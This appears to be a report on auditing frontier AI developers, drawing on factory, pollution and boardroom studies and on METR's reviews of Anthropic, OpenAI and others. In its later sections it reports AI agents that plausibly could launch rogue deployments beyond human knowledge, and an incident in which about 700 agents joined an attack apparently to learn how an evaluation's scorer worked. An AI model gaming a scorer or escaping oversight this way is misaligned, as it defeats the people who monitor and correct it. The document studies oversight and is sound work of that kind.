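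The last two rows of the table are the hardest to interpret. Violations fell steeply as audits accumulated. Factories may have fixed what the auditors found, or managers may have learned what auditors check and how to hide violations. An auditor could tell which by occasionally sending a new team with a different checklist. If the factory has improved, the new team should also find little.

### Advance notice

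Factories had several weeks' warning of announced audits, but auditors reported only 0.2 more violations per audit when they came unannounced. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for this difference of just below zero to about half a violation. Notice may therefore have made no difference, or it may have let factories hide about one violation in every two audits.

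The average may be so small partly because notice helps with some violations but not others. A manager can clear a blocked aisle in an afternoon, but would struggle to add an emergency exit in three weeks. An AI developer can likewise put someone on the night shift for the week of the auditor's visit, but it can't easily have someone read last March's alerts retroactively.

This suggests a way to get some of the benefit of surprise from an announced visit. The auditor agrees the date in advance, and on arrival picks a past night at random and asks for that night's alerts, the rota, and the names of whoever closed the alerts. Because the developer doesn't know which night it will have to explain, it can prepare only by keeping every night in order, which is what the auditor wants. The method can't uncover facts that left no record, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would need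 to keep them longer.

Even then, a short-notice visit would better show how people behave on an ordinary day. Logs may show that someone closed 300 alerts between two and three in the morning, but not that he was also answering customer support calls.

### Who pays the inspector

In the factory data, who paid for an audit mattered about twice as much as familiarity, though most of the worry about embedded auditors is about familiarity, as in Chiodo's complaint about Friday drinks. Audits paid for by the factory or its agent reported 8% fewer violations than audits paid for by the brand. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and Short and colleagues found no sign that the brands based this decision on how well the factory was run.

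The comparison isn't quite fair to Chiodo, because the factory study counts an auditor as familiar if she has visited at least once before, which is much less contact than sharing an office for six months. Still, the study suggests that replacing the auditor's staff while the developer still pays for the audit would address familiarity, which is a smaller problem than the payment.

A second Indian experiment, in Gujarat, shows how large the payment problem can become. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true emissions were typically higher. Over two years, the researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid for a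 group of plants, to give the auditors a reason to be accurate.

Duflo and colleagues report that after the auditors' incentives changed, the auditors reported more truthfully and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell substantially. The plants then cut their emissions. By contrast, doubling the visits had produced many more citations but only slightly better compliance. Because the auditors' assignment and payment changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

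More disclosure would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors' reports were already false. Similarly, an engineer's full account of the night shift at an AI developer will do little good if the auditor, hoping for another contract, reports that monitoring is adequate.

The Gujarat reports that landed just below the emissions standard also suggest rechecking AI audits whose results repeatedly just meet a requirement. Suppose a developer's policy requires its monitor to catch 95% of staged incidents, and one auditor's reports over two years always put the figure at 95% or 96%. Someone other than that auditor should rerun a few of the tests. The cluster doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because engineers may work on a monitor until it passes and then stop. In Gujarat, only a comparison with the true emissions showed that the reports were false.

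### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases "resident inspectors" at nuclear power plants. They work on site throughout the year, watching routine operations and following up on problems, while specialists from outside the plant visit for particular inspections. The commission limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. American bank regulators have also stationed teams of examiners inside the largest banks. These inspectors and examiners are the closest existing models for embedded auditors, although they work for the government and have legal powers that an AI auditor mostly lacks.

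Keeping inspectors on site removes much of the problem of advance notice, since a plant cannot tidy up before an inspector arrives if the inspector is already there. It should also improve targeting, where the random inspections in India fell short, because a resident inspector who hears every morning what broke overnight has a fairly good idea of where to look.

Being on site doesn't give every resident supervisor equally good evidence. An inspector at a nuclear plant can see that a pump is leaking. A bank examiner works largely from accounts and risk models that the bank produced, and someone at the bank usually has to explain them. Being on site gives her easier access to staff but little more independent evidence. An embedded auditor at an AI developer is in a position more like the examiner's, because she can't see an unmonitored agent by walking round the office. She would need her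 own access to the computing records to count the agents without relying on the developer's figures.

The factory study can't say how familiarity grows over months of daily contact, and it would be rash to multiply its 4% by the number of days. It does offer one discouraging detail for those who hope that a colleague will keep a familiar auditor honest. Short and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the 10,648 audits with at least two auditors, and the effect of having a returning member was about the same. (In some of those teams, both auditors may have been returning.)

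Rotation limits the damage but can waste what the residents have learned, especially if they all leave at once. Suppose a developer hosts four embedded auditors for a year each. If all four leave in December, the January team is entirely new, and an engineer who had been working up to mentioning something has to start again with someone else. If one leaves every three months instead, the team always includes someone who has been there for at least nine months and someone who arrived less than three months ago. The newcomer can question practices the others may have got used to, such as nobody reading the alerts at night, and the others can tell her which engineer to ask.

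The team would still need someone outside the building to decide how serious the answer is. Residents can record the facts the same day, and a colleague who has never worked at the developer can grade them. This keeps most of the advantage of being close to the staff, because residents who need to stay on good terms with them no longer have to be the strict ones. The grader will sometimes misjudge a problem for lack of context, so the residents should be able to object in writing, and the auditor should keep both opinions on file for their successors.

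## How auditing differs from board oversight

If nobody reads the monitor's alerts at night, an auditor can record the gap and grade it as serious, but it usually can't make the company fix it. The board of directors can, because it supervises management and may overrule or dismiss executives. But directors share the auditor's main difficulty, since most of what they know about the company comes from the people they supervise. Economists who study boards have proposed that a board may learn more if it interferes less. If the same were true of auditors, a developer would tell a lenient auditor more than a strict one.

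### Six differences

| | Board of directors | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The company and its owners, or a mission written into the company's charter | People who rely on the audit, many of them outside the company |
| What it may see | Almost anything it asks for | Whatever the contract or the law allows |
| How often it meets management | Usually several times a year | Anything from once a year to every day |
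| Whether it advises | Yes | Little or not at all |
| What it can decide | Strategy, budgets, major launches and who runs the company | What its own report says |
| To whom it reports | The company's owners | The board and management, and sometimes a regulator or the public |

The board formally has much better access than an external auditor, but many directors have full-time jobs at other companies, as Adams and Ferreira (2005) note in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, and rely on the chief executive to tell them what they need to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board meets six times a year for five hours and spends a tenth of its time on safety. It would then spend three hours a year on all safety matters, about as long as an embedded auditor spends at the company in one morning.

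Boards may also have less power to decide than their directors think. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed directors and chief executives of Swedish listed companies and asked who usually makes the final decision on strategy. Directors ranked the board first and management last, while chief executives ranked themselves first.

The law gives directors a reason to ask questions. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and to respond to its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and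 no regular schedule for discussing food safety. This is about as close as company law comes to requiring boards to schedule discussions of serious risks.

However, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the people who ate the ice cream. A director of an AI developer can take a risk to the public seriously because it might lead to lawsuits or legal violations, and may well care about the public too. An auditor should report the risk even if the company would never have to pay for the harm.

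### Why a friendly board may learn more

Adams and Ferreira (2007) model a single board that both monitors and advises the chief executive, as American boards do. Monitoring here means taking control of a decision away from him. He dislikes this because he values control and doesn't always want what shareholders want, but he likes advice because it makes his projects more valuable and he can ignore it. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed.

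1. Shareholders choose a board that is more or less independent of the chief executive. Less independent directors find it costlier to monitor him, because some of their careers depend on him.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. There is some chance that only the chief executive has learned an important fact about it, and he chooses whether to tell the board.
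3. The board collects some information of its own and decides how hard to try to take control of the decision.
4. If the board succeeds, it picks the project. If it fails, it gives advice, possibly slanted towards the project it prefers, and the chief executive picks.

The chief executive has to think ahead when he reaches the second step. An informed board has more to gain from control, so it will try harder to get it. Suppose that losing control costs him 10 points, and that better advice is worth 2 points to him if he keeps control. (The numbers are invented.)

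| | Chance that the board takes control if he is silent | Chance if he tells | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly board | 20% | 30% | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Independent board | 50% | 80% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 |

The chief executive tells the friendly board the important fact but tells the independent board nothing. The friendly board takes control of only 30% of decisions, but it knows the fact when it does, whereas the independent board takes control of half of them without knowing it. Shareholders may therefore do better with the friendly board, even though they would like the chief executive to face strict monitoring.

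The conflict between advising and monitoring disappears if different people do the two jobs. Companies in several European countries have a supervisory board that is separate from the management board, and Adams and Ferreira show that a chief executive in such a system can seek advice without giving his monitors information they could use against him. Making the monitors more independent then does no harm. But they don't hear what he tells his advisers, so they need another source of information.

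### Adding the value of advice to the reporting rule

The simple reporting rule weighed *S*, the cost of telling, against *q* × *C*, the expected cost of hiding, but left out any benefit from telling. If *B* is the value of the advice that the developer gets in return, it tells if

*S* − *B* < *q* × *C*

In the earlier example, reporting the lack of night cover delayed a release by three weeks. A director who has run a 24-hour control room might know how to staff one quickly and cut that delay by a week and a half. But if the board might also block the launch, reporting the gap becomes riskier.

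| Listener | *S* | *B* | *S* − *B* | *q* × *C* | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board that mostly advises | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Tells |
| Board that may block the launch | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Hides |
| Auditor who may not advise | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Hides |

The second row is quite sensitive to the chance that the launch is blocked. If a block would add ten weeks, a 20% chance of one raises *S* from 3 to 5. But the executive would stop talking once that chance passed 5%, since 3 + 0.05 × 10 − 1.5 = 2.

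Because of the difference in the third row, the friendly-board result does not apply directly to auditors. An auditor that designed the company's night rota would later have to judge its own work, so there is a good case for forbidding auditors to advise. A friendly board gives the executive advice in exchange for candour. An auditor barred from advising has none to offer, so being friendly only makes it less likely to act on what it hears.

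The model also leaves out the auditor's main tool, its ability to discover what a company hasn't disclosed. Adams and Ferreira assume that the board can't benefit from punishing a chief executive for staying silent, because directors often don't know what information to ask for and he may have none to give. This makes *q* × *C* zero in the rule, so he discloses information only if *B* is greater than *S*. An auditor exists largely to raise *q* by learning which tests the company has run and who was on duty. A strict auditor that often finds things out for itself may be told more than a lenient one, which is the opposite of the friendly-board result.

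*B* need not be exactly zero. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations, and a developer may find some of them useful. Employees can also gain from an audit in ways their chief executive doesn't. An engineer who has asked twice for a bigger alert team would probably welcome an auditor's recommendation for one. Her *B* is positive even though the auditor gives her no advice, which is one more reason to interview people below the top executives.

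### What studies of boards have observed

Few researchers have been able to see what a chief executive tells the board. Most infer it from profits, dismissals or takeovers, so their results may support the friendly-board theory without showing that anyone shared more information.

Adams surveyed all 1,796 directors and chief executives of listed companies who lived in Sweden, and 502 directors and 126 chief executives replied. Directors rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Those who said the chief executive often asked for their advice were more likely to say that management had given them enough information about a recent strategic decision. Among directors who worked in the same industry as the company, those who spent more time evaluating management tended to feel less informed, but this was not true of directors in general.

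These results fit the theory, but they rely on directors' own sense of how informed they were. The average score for having received sufficient information was 4.8 out of 6, and a director who didn't realize the chief executive was withholding information would have had no reason to give a lower one. Causation could also run the other way, because a chief executive would naturally ask for advice from the directors who already know most about the business. Advising and evaluating may also conflict less than the theory suggests. The correlation between them was only −0.11, so many directors evidently do some of both.

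Friendship seems to encourage conversation. *Collaboration in the boardroom* (Westphal, 1999) reports that social ties between chief executives and outside directors can increase a board's involvement and the company's performance, because directors and executives then exchange advice more often. The frequency of these exchanges is better evidence about communication than profits would be, but it doesn't show whether chief executives ever used them to admit to something embarrassing. Gulati and Westphal (1999) argue that sharing a director can make an alliance between two companies more or less likely, depending on how chief executives and outside directors get on.

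Friendships between directors and a chief executive can weaken a board's oversight. *Does the Rolodex Matter?* finds that a chief executive who belongs to the same social networks as several directors is less likely to be fired for poor performance. This holds even after the analysis allows for the executive's ability and for the possibility that friends on the board have better information about whether the bad results were the executive's fault. The equivalent failure for an auditor would be to learn about a problem from a friend at the developer and leave it out of the report.

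Research on strict boards relies more heavily on inference. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American stocks, from 1998 to 2006. It counted a board as monitoring intensively if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of its audit, pay and nominations committees. These boards were quicker to replace a chief executive after weak results, and their companies had less excess executive pay and more reliable earnings figures. But the companies also made worse acquisitions, invested less in research, produced lower-quality patents and had a lower market value relative to their assets.

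Faleye and colleagues attribute the drop in innovation to chief executives choosing safe projects when they don't feel supported. This differs from hiding information, and the data would look much the same if the directors were too busy with committee work to give good advice. The losses were greater at companies that needed more advice, which fits either explanation. It is also unclear whether the result should discourage strict oversight of an AI developer, because a board that makes its chief executive avoid a risky project may make everyone else safer even if it costs shareholders money.

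Rules that forced some American companies to appoint more outside directors in the early 2000s provide better evidence about cause and effect. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding outsiders improved a company's performance when information about it was easy to get, and worsened performance when it was hard to get. They used stock analysts' forecasts to judge how hard it was. Their reasoning is presumably that if professionals who follow a company all year can't predict its earnings, a part-time director will struggle too.

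Duchin and colleagues didn't observe what executives told the new directors, but their result doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything. An outsider can make a bad decision about a business just because it is complicated. A frontier AI developer is very hard to understand, so outside directors there may well do harm unless someone does the work of informing them. A poorly informed auditor can't push the company into a bad project, but it can tell the public that the monitoring is adequate when it isn't.

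Some findings from the same reforms count against the idea that independence makes managers secretive. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012), in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, compared 1,892 companies, of which about 30% had too few independent directors to satisfy the new rules. After those companies complied, investors were generally at less of a disadvantage to insiders, and managers published earnings forecasts more often and more precisely. Independent directors may have insisted on getting the information they need to do their jobs.

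The exception was companies with entrenched managers, for example because insiders owned a lot of the shares or the current chief executive had been in charge when many of the directors joined. At those companies, forecasts became rarer and vaguer after the board became more independent. Armstrong and colleagues measured what managers told the stock market rather than the board. Still, the pattern suggests that the friendly-board problem is worst where the chief executive is powerful enough to resist, and several AI developers have a founder in charge.

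Most other studies of boards examine directors whom the companies chose. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn in a survey of the field that many findings therefore reflect how companies select directors as well as what directors then do. An open chief executive may appoint friends because he has nothing to fear from them, and his board will then be friendly and well informed. Developers that volunteer for monthly audit meetings raise the same selection problem.

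A board can get information from executives other than the chief executive, and at one AI developer much has already depended on one of them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) suggests that directors with social ties to these executives may get unfiltered information and use it to check what the chief executive says. It also raises the possibility that the chief executive uses those ties to strengthen his own position.

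### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, summarises what reporters had learned about the directors' complaints. Altman had allegedly misled them, most notably by giving one director the false impression that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner removed from the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of times he believed Altman had misled executives.

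Toner gave her own account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* later that month. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These are her claims, and she was on the losing side of the dispute. An investigation concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

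Of these problems, an external auditor could have helped most with those involving the safety processes. If the chief executive tells the board that a model went through a particular review, an auditor can ask for the record of the review and talk to the people who did it. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could also compare what management told the board with the company's files. Directors rarely have time to make these checks themselves.

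An auditor could also have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise to give 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had been "struggling for compute". Computing records would show how much the team received, but the auditor would first need to establish what the 20% was a share of and by when the team was due to get it.

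An auditor who met staff every month would probably have heard about ChatGPT before its release. That would have helped the directors only if the auditor was allowed to talk to them and realised they didn't know, and it might easily have assumed they did. The startup fund was a matter for a financial auditor or a register of directors' interests. An auditor is unlikely to learn what one person said privately to a director about another director's wishes, unless one of them complains.

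An auditor also could not have decided what to do about any of it. The directors could, but according to Transformer, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he was soon back in charge. The directors had said very little in public about their reasons. A report from an outside auditor on specific false statements might have persuaded some of the staff that the board's concerns had some basis. It might also have made no difference, since employees had their own reasons to want the company to stay intact, including the value of their shares.

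Employees also had no confidential way to share relevant information with the later investigation, according to Transformer's summary of a *Washington Post* report. An engineer with such information would have had to judge whether the chief executive, who had been reinstated by then, would find out. An auditor who had already been meeting staff for a year might have offered them a safer way to speak, if the auditor's contract protected them.

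The case is consistent with the friendly-board theory. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, so sharing information with them was risky for him, and he may have thought their advice was worth little. But he may also have been busy, or have disagreed with them about what a board needs to know. The case shows more clearly that a board may not get information even when it has every legal right to it.

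### An auditor who reports to the board

Auditing and board oversight can be combined so that the auditor investigates and the board acts on the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards and executives receive full audit reports even when the public gets only a summary or a redacted version. In American financial auditing, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and supervises its work, so the auditor can talk to someone other than the managers whose accounts it is checking.

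An AI developer could give this role to a board safety committee. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and announced that September that the group would become an independent board committee, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Such a committee needs information that doesn't come from the people who want to release the model. It could meet the auditor every quarter without executives present, and either side should be able to call extra meetings.

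Reporting to a powerful committee makes executives less willing to tell the auditor about problems, because anything they say will reach people who can block a launch. They then lose five weeks by telling the auditor, instead of three. With *C* at 10 and no advice in return, they will tell only if *q* is above 0.5, compared with 0.3 for an auditor who doesn't report to the board. But the committee can also raise *C*, since it can get an executive dismissed for deceiving the auditor. If that doubles *C* to 20, executives will tell the auditor as long as *q* is above 0.25. The committee should therefore make clear in advance that it will treat hiding a problem as far worse than having one.

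The auditor can also make executives more candid with the board. In the earlier table, an executive hid the missing night cover from a board that might block the launch, because *S* − *B* was 3.5 and *q* × *C* was only 2. If the auditor raises the chance that the board will find out anyway, *q*, from 0.2 to 0.4, then *q* × *C* becomes 4, which is more than 3.5. The executive will then probably bring up the problem himself and get the director's advice on staffing.

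It would help if the committee didn't include every director. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can do part of the job of a separate supervisory board, leaving other directors free to advise. A chief executive might then discuss a half-formed worry with a director who isn't on the safety committee. The separation would be imperfect, because all the directors still sit on one board and that director may have a duty to pass the worry on. The results of Faleye and colleagues also suggest that putting most of the independent directors on several monitoring committees at once is a mistake.

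The greater danger is that the auditor and the committee each assume the other will find the problems. Suppose each would find half of a company's serious problems working alone. If they search independently, together they find 75%. But if each makes less effort because the other is there, and finds only a quarter, together they find 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%, so the company would have been safer with only one of them working at full effort. They also find fewer problems if both rely on the same slides from management, because they will then miss the same ones.

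Directors may be especially tempted to relax their oversight after an audit because Delaware law generally protects them when they rely in good faith on a report from an expert they chose with reasonable care. A committee that has read "no major concerns" may not ask whether the auditor examined the whole company or spent three weeks on one model. After sending the report, the auditor may likewise assume that any further oversight is the committee's responsibility.

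Routine paperwork would prevent much of this. For each major risk, the auditor and committee could write down who is checking it, what evidence they are using, and which parts nobody is checking. For each serious finding, the committee would record a decision, a deadline and the name of the executive responsible. At the next scheduled meeting, the auditor would check whether the company had carried out the decision. When management corrects factual errors in a draft report, the committee should also receive the original draft so that it can see what changed.

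None of this helps if the committee reads about the missing night cover and does nothing. Its members may be friends of the chief executive, or may agree with him that three weeks is too long to wait. Brundage and colleagues propose sometimes sending the full report to regulators as well. The auditor's contract could require that a serious finding go to the full board if the committee has not answered it after 30 days, and to a regulator if it has not answered after 60.

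## What reviews of AI developers have brought out

Most of the evidence on how auditors learn of problems comes from accounting and factories, but some now comes from reviews of AI developers. Since October 2025, METR has carried out at least five such reviews that relied on non-public information. They allow a rough test of the first premise in the case for scheduled contact, that staff know material things that requested records do not show.

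| Subject of the review | Dates | Contact with the developer | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Internal documents, written answers, calls and interviews | Risk very low, though some of the reasoning was overconfident |
| Anthropic's case on automated research | Published May 2026 | Non-public materials, some of them from earlier work together | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it |
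| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Use of internal models, non-public information, a private report to each company | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
| The Hugging Face incident | Published 26 August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI's offices | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Internal data, frequent meetings with two researchers, about 15 interviews | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

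### Asking Anthropic twice

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as spoiling safety research. METR received the unredacted draft on 20 August. Anthropic later gave METR an internal review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. The two organizations talked in a shared Slack channel.

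METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that its judgement would rest on, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. It then asked for more detail on five subjects: how Anthropic had checked its monitors, a deceptive persona that early versions of the model had shown, the growth in computing power between models, the training pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

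METR learned a good deal more about two of the five by asking again. Anthropic corrected its answer about the chain of thought. It first gave a little information about how it estimated computing power and later gave a fuller account, but METR still couldn't verify the estimates.

The correction only partly fits the premise, because nothing in METR's account suggests that someone at Anthropic knew the right answer all along. Anthropic found the evidence when it looked again. A follow-up question can therefore lead to a fact that nobody in the conversation knew, which is a reason for repeated contact even if staff have nothing to confide.

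METR got less from its attempt to check the answers with employees. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could then arrange private one-to-one interviews with them or with other staff. It had completed only one interview when it published. Employees who volunteer this way are probably more at ease with their employer than most. METR also took a simpler precaution, asking Anthropic to let its employees read the company's written answers. An engineer will spot a false statement about her own work much faster than an auditor will, but she still has to decide to tell someone.

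The exchange also changed what Anthropic published. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared, many because Anthropic had revised its report.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but had reservations about how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its aims. It also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Anthropic had based its case partly on the absence of worrying incidents, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search for them was.

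### When staff are wrong about their own work

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in another risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no".

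A survey can record what staff know, but METR doubted that staff knew the answer here. An experiment summarised in METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* gives some reason for that doubt. Software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. Honest employees may all share a mistake like this, so an auditor may not discover it even by interviewing many of them.

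METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, mostly because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR had worked with Anthropic for years by then, so the review is some evidence that an auditor can still be critical of a developer it knows well. But a finding that its argument is weak harms a developer much less than a finding that its model is dangerous. In each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports so far, METR has faulted some of the reasoning and agreed that the risk was low. METR may well have been right each time, but a lenient auditor would have produced the same pattern.

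Anthropic planned to amend its report in response, and METR published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated the changes. Readers can therefore see how strong the company's case was before METR's feedback. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that some of the non-public evidence came to METR through other collaborations. An auditor that works with a developer repeatedly can use what it learned earlier to check later claims.

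### What METR says its relationships changed

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how they used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

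METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on which non-public information METR could release, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR called an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR judged that AI agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

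However, any company could withdraw from the exercise without public disclosure until it had approved the use of its information. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Milgrom's buyers treat silence as bad news, but the public can't do the same if it doesn't know which companies are silent. On the other hand, a nervous company may have agreed to start only because it could withdraw.

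METR explained why it offered this option in the second footnote to the executive summary. It wrote that its work depends on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgements along the way. It gave several examples:

- It let companies leave silently.
- It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.
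- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR added that it stood by its conclusions. Its account is unusually frank, and it is probably true because it is unflattering to METR. But people don't always notice when they are being lenient with someone they like, so the list may be incomplete.

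The examples mostly concern what METR told the public. None of them suggests that it asked fewer questions or checked the answers less carefully. METR also dropped claims it couldn't defend, as a careful auditor should, although an auditor with no relationships to protect might have looked for better evidence. Avoiding comparisons between the companies is a more serious loss. If one of the four monitored its agents much less well than the others, its staff, customers and regulators would benefit from knowing that.

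KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. That removes the influence of payment, which had a stronger effect than familiarity in the factory audits. But METR's footnote shows that an auditor who charges no fee is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to invite it back.

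### Six days at OpenAI

An incident prompted the Hugging Face investigation, which METR's *Featured Research* page lists as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Its three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and a list of seven agreed questions.

METR reported that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because software leaves logs, records could be a better source of information about the agents than staff. Three people reading 70,000 items in six days would each have to read almost 3,900 a day, so they must have relied heavily on searching, sampling or AI.

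Logs are much less useful for answering questions about the company, such as whether an engineer had warned that this might happen and what her manager said. Investigators with a fixed list of questions about the agents are unlikely to hear about that unless someone volunteers it. Staff have little time to decide whether to trust three researchers who arrive after a public embarrassment and leave within a week.

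### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest public record of what an auditor can learn from a frontier developer. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and whether a bottleneck was likely to slow progress again.

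*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's summary of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcounts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects, which were agreed beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

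Two Anthropic researchers also met METR frequently, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They were probably the best people to ask, but they also helped to shape the analysis that METR was supposed to be checking. In the experiments on negotiation, auditors gave way more easily to people they thought highly competent, as METR thought these researchers were.

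*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to. The assessment would therefore not have met even Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level, which requires letting an evaluator query the model. But METR saw headcounts and spending records, which Charnock and colleagues don't mention even at their highest level. For assessing how fast a company is working, seeing those records instead of testing the models was the right choice.

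Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. If that is right, the assessment took about 27 person-weeks, more than seven times the effort three people could put in over six days at OpenAI.

### The estimate of doubled speed

Several numbers from the assessment have circulated, and they measure different things. The benchmark figures use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

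| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | Statistical analysis, allowing only for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other assumptions about how hard the tests are | Alternative analyses, most of which fit the data about equally well |
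| About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising | Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | The judgement of most of METR's team |
| About 80% | Share of the speed-up that comes from AI | A guess, with a lot of uncertainty |
| About 12 times | How much faster staff said the best internal model made them | Informal Slack polls |

The estimate could be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the growth figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Brinsa adds that the team did not all agree about the doubling. The team was confident, though, that faster growth in the computing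 power used for training was not the cause.

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, but staff could be right about the factor of 12 without contradicting the factor of 2. Suppose that 45% of the time it takes to improve a model goes on things that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for training runs, and AI makes the other 55% go 12 times faster. The work now takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half as long as before, so progress doubles. The polls would then be accurate, but an auditor who used staff's reports about their own work to judge the company's pace would overestimate it.

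### What METR learned from records and from people

Records were the main evidence for the pace of progress, since test scores show how fast the models improved and computing records rule out one explanation. Interviews with staff were more useful for finding the cause. Brinsa recounts that one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. A company's files would not show the experiments that nobody ran. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and an auditor who had interviewed only one of them could have reached a clear and possibly wrong answer.

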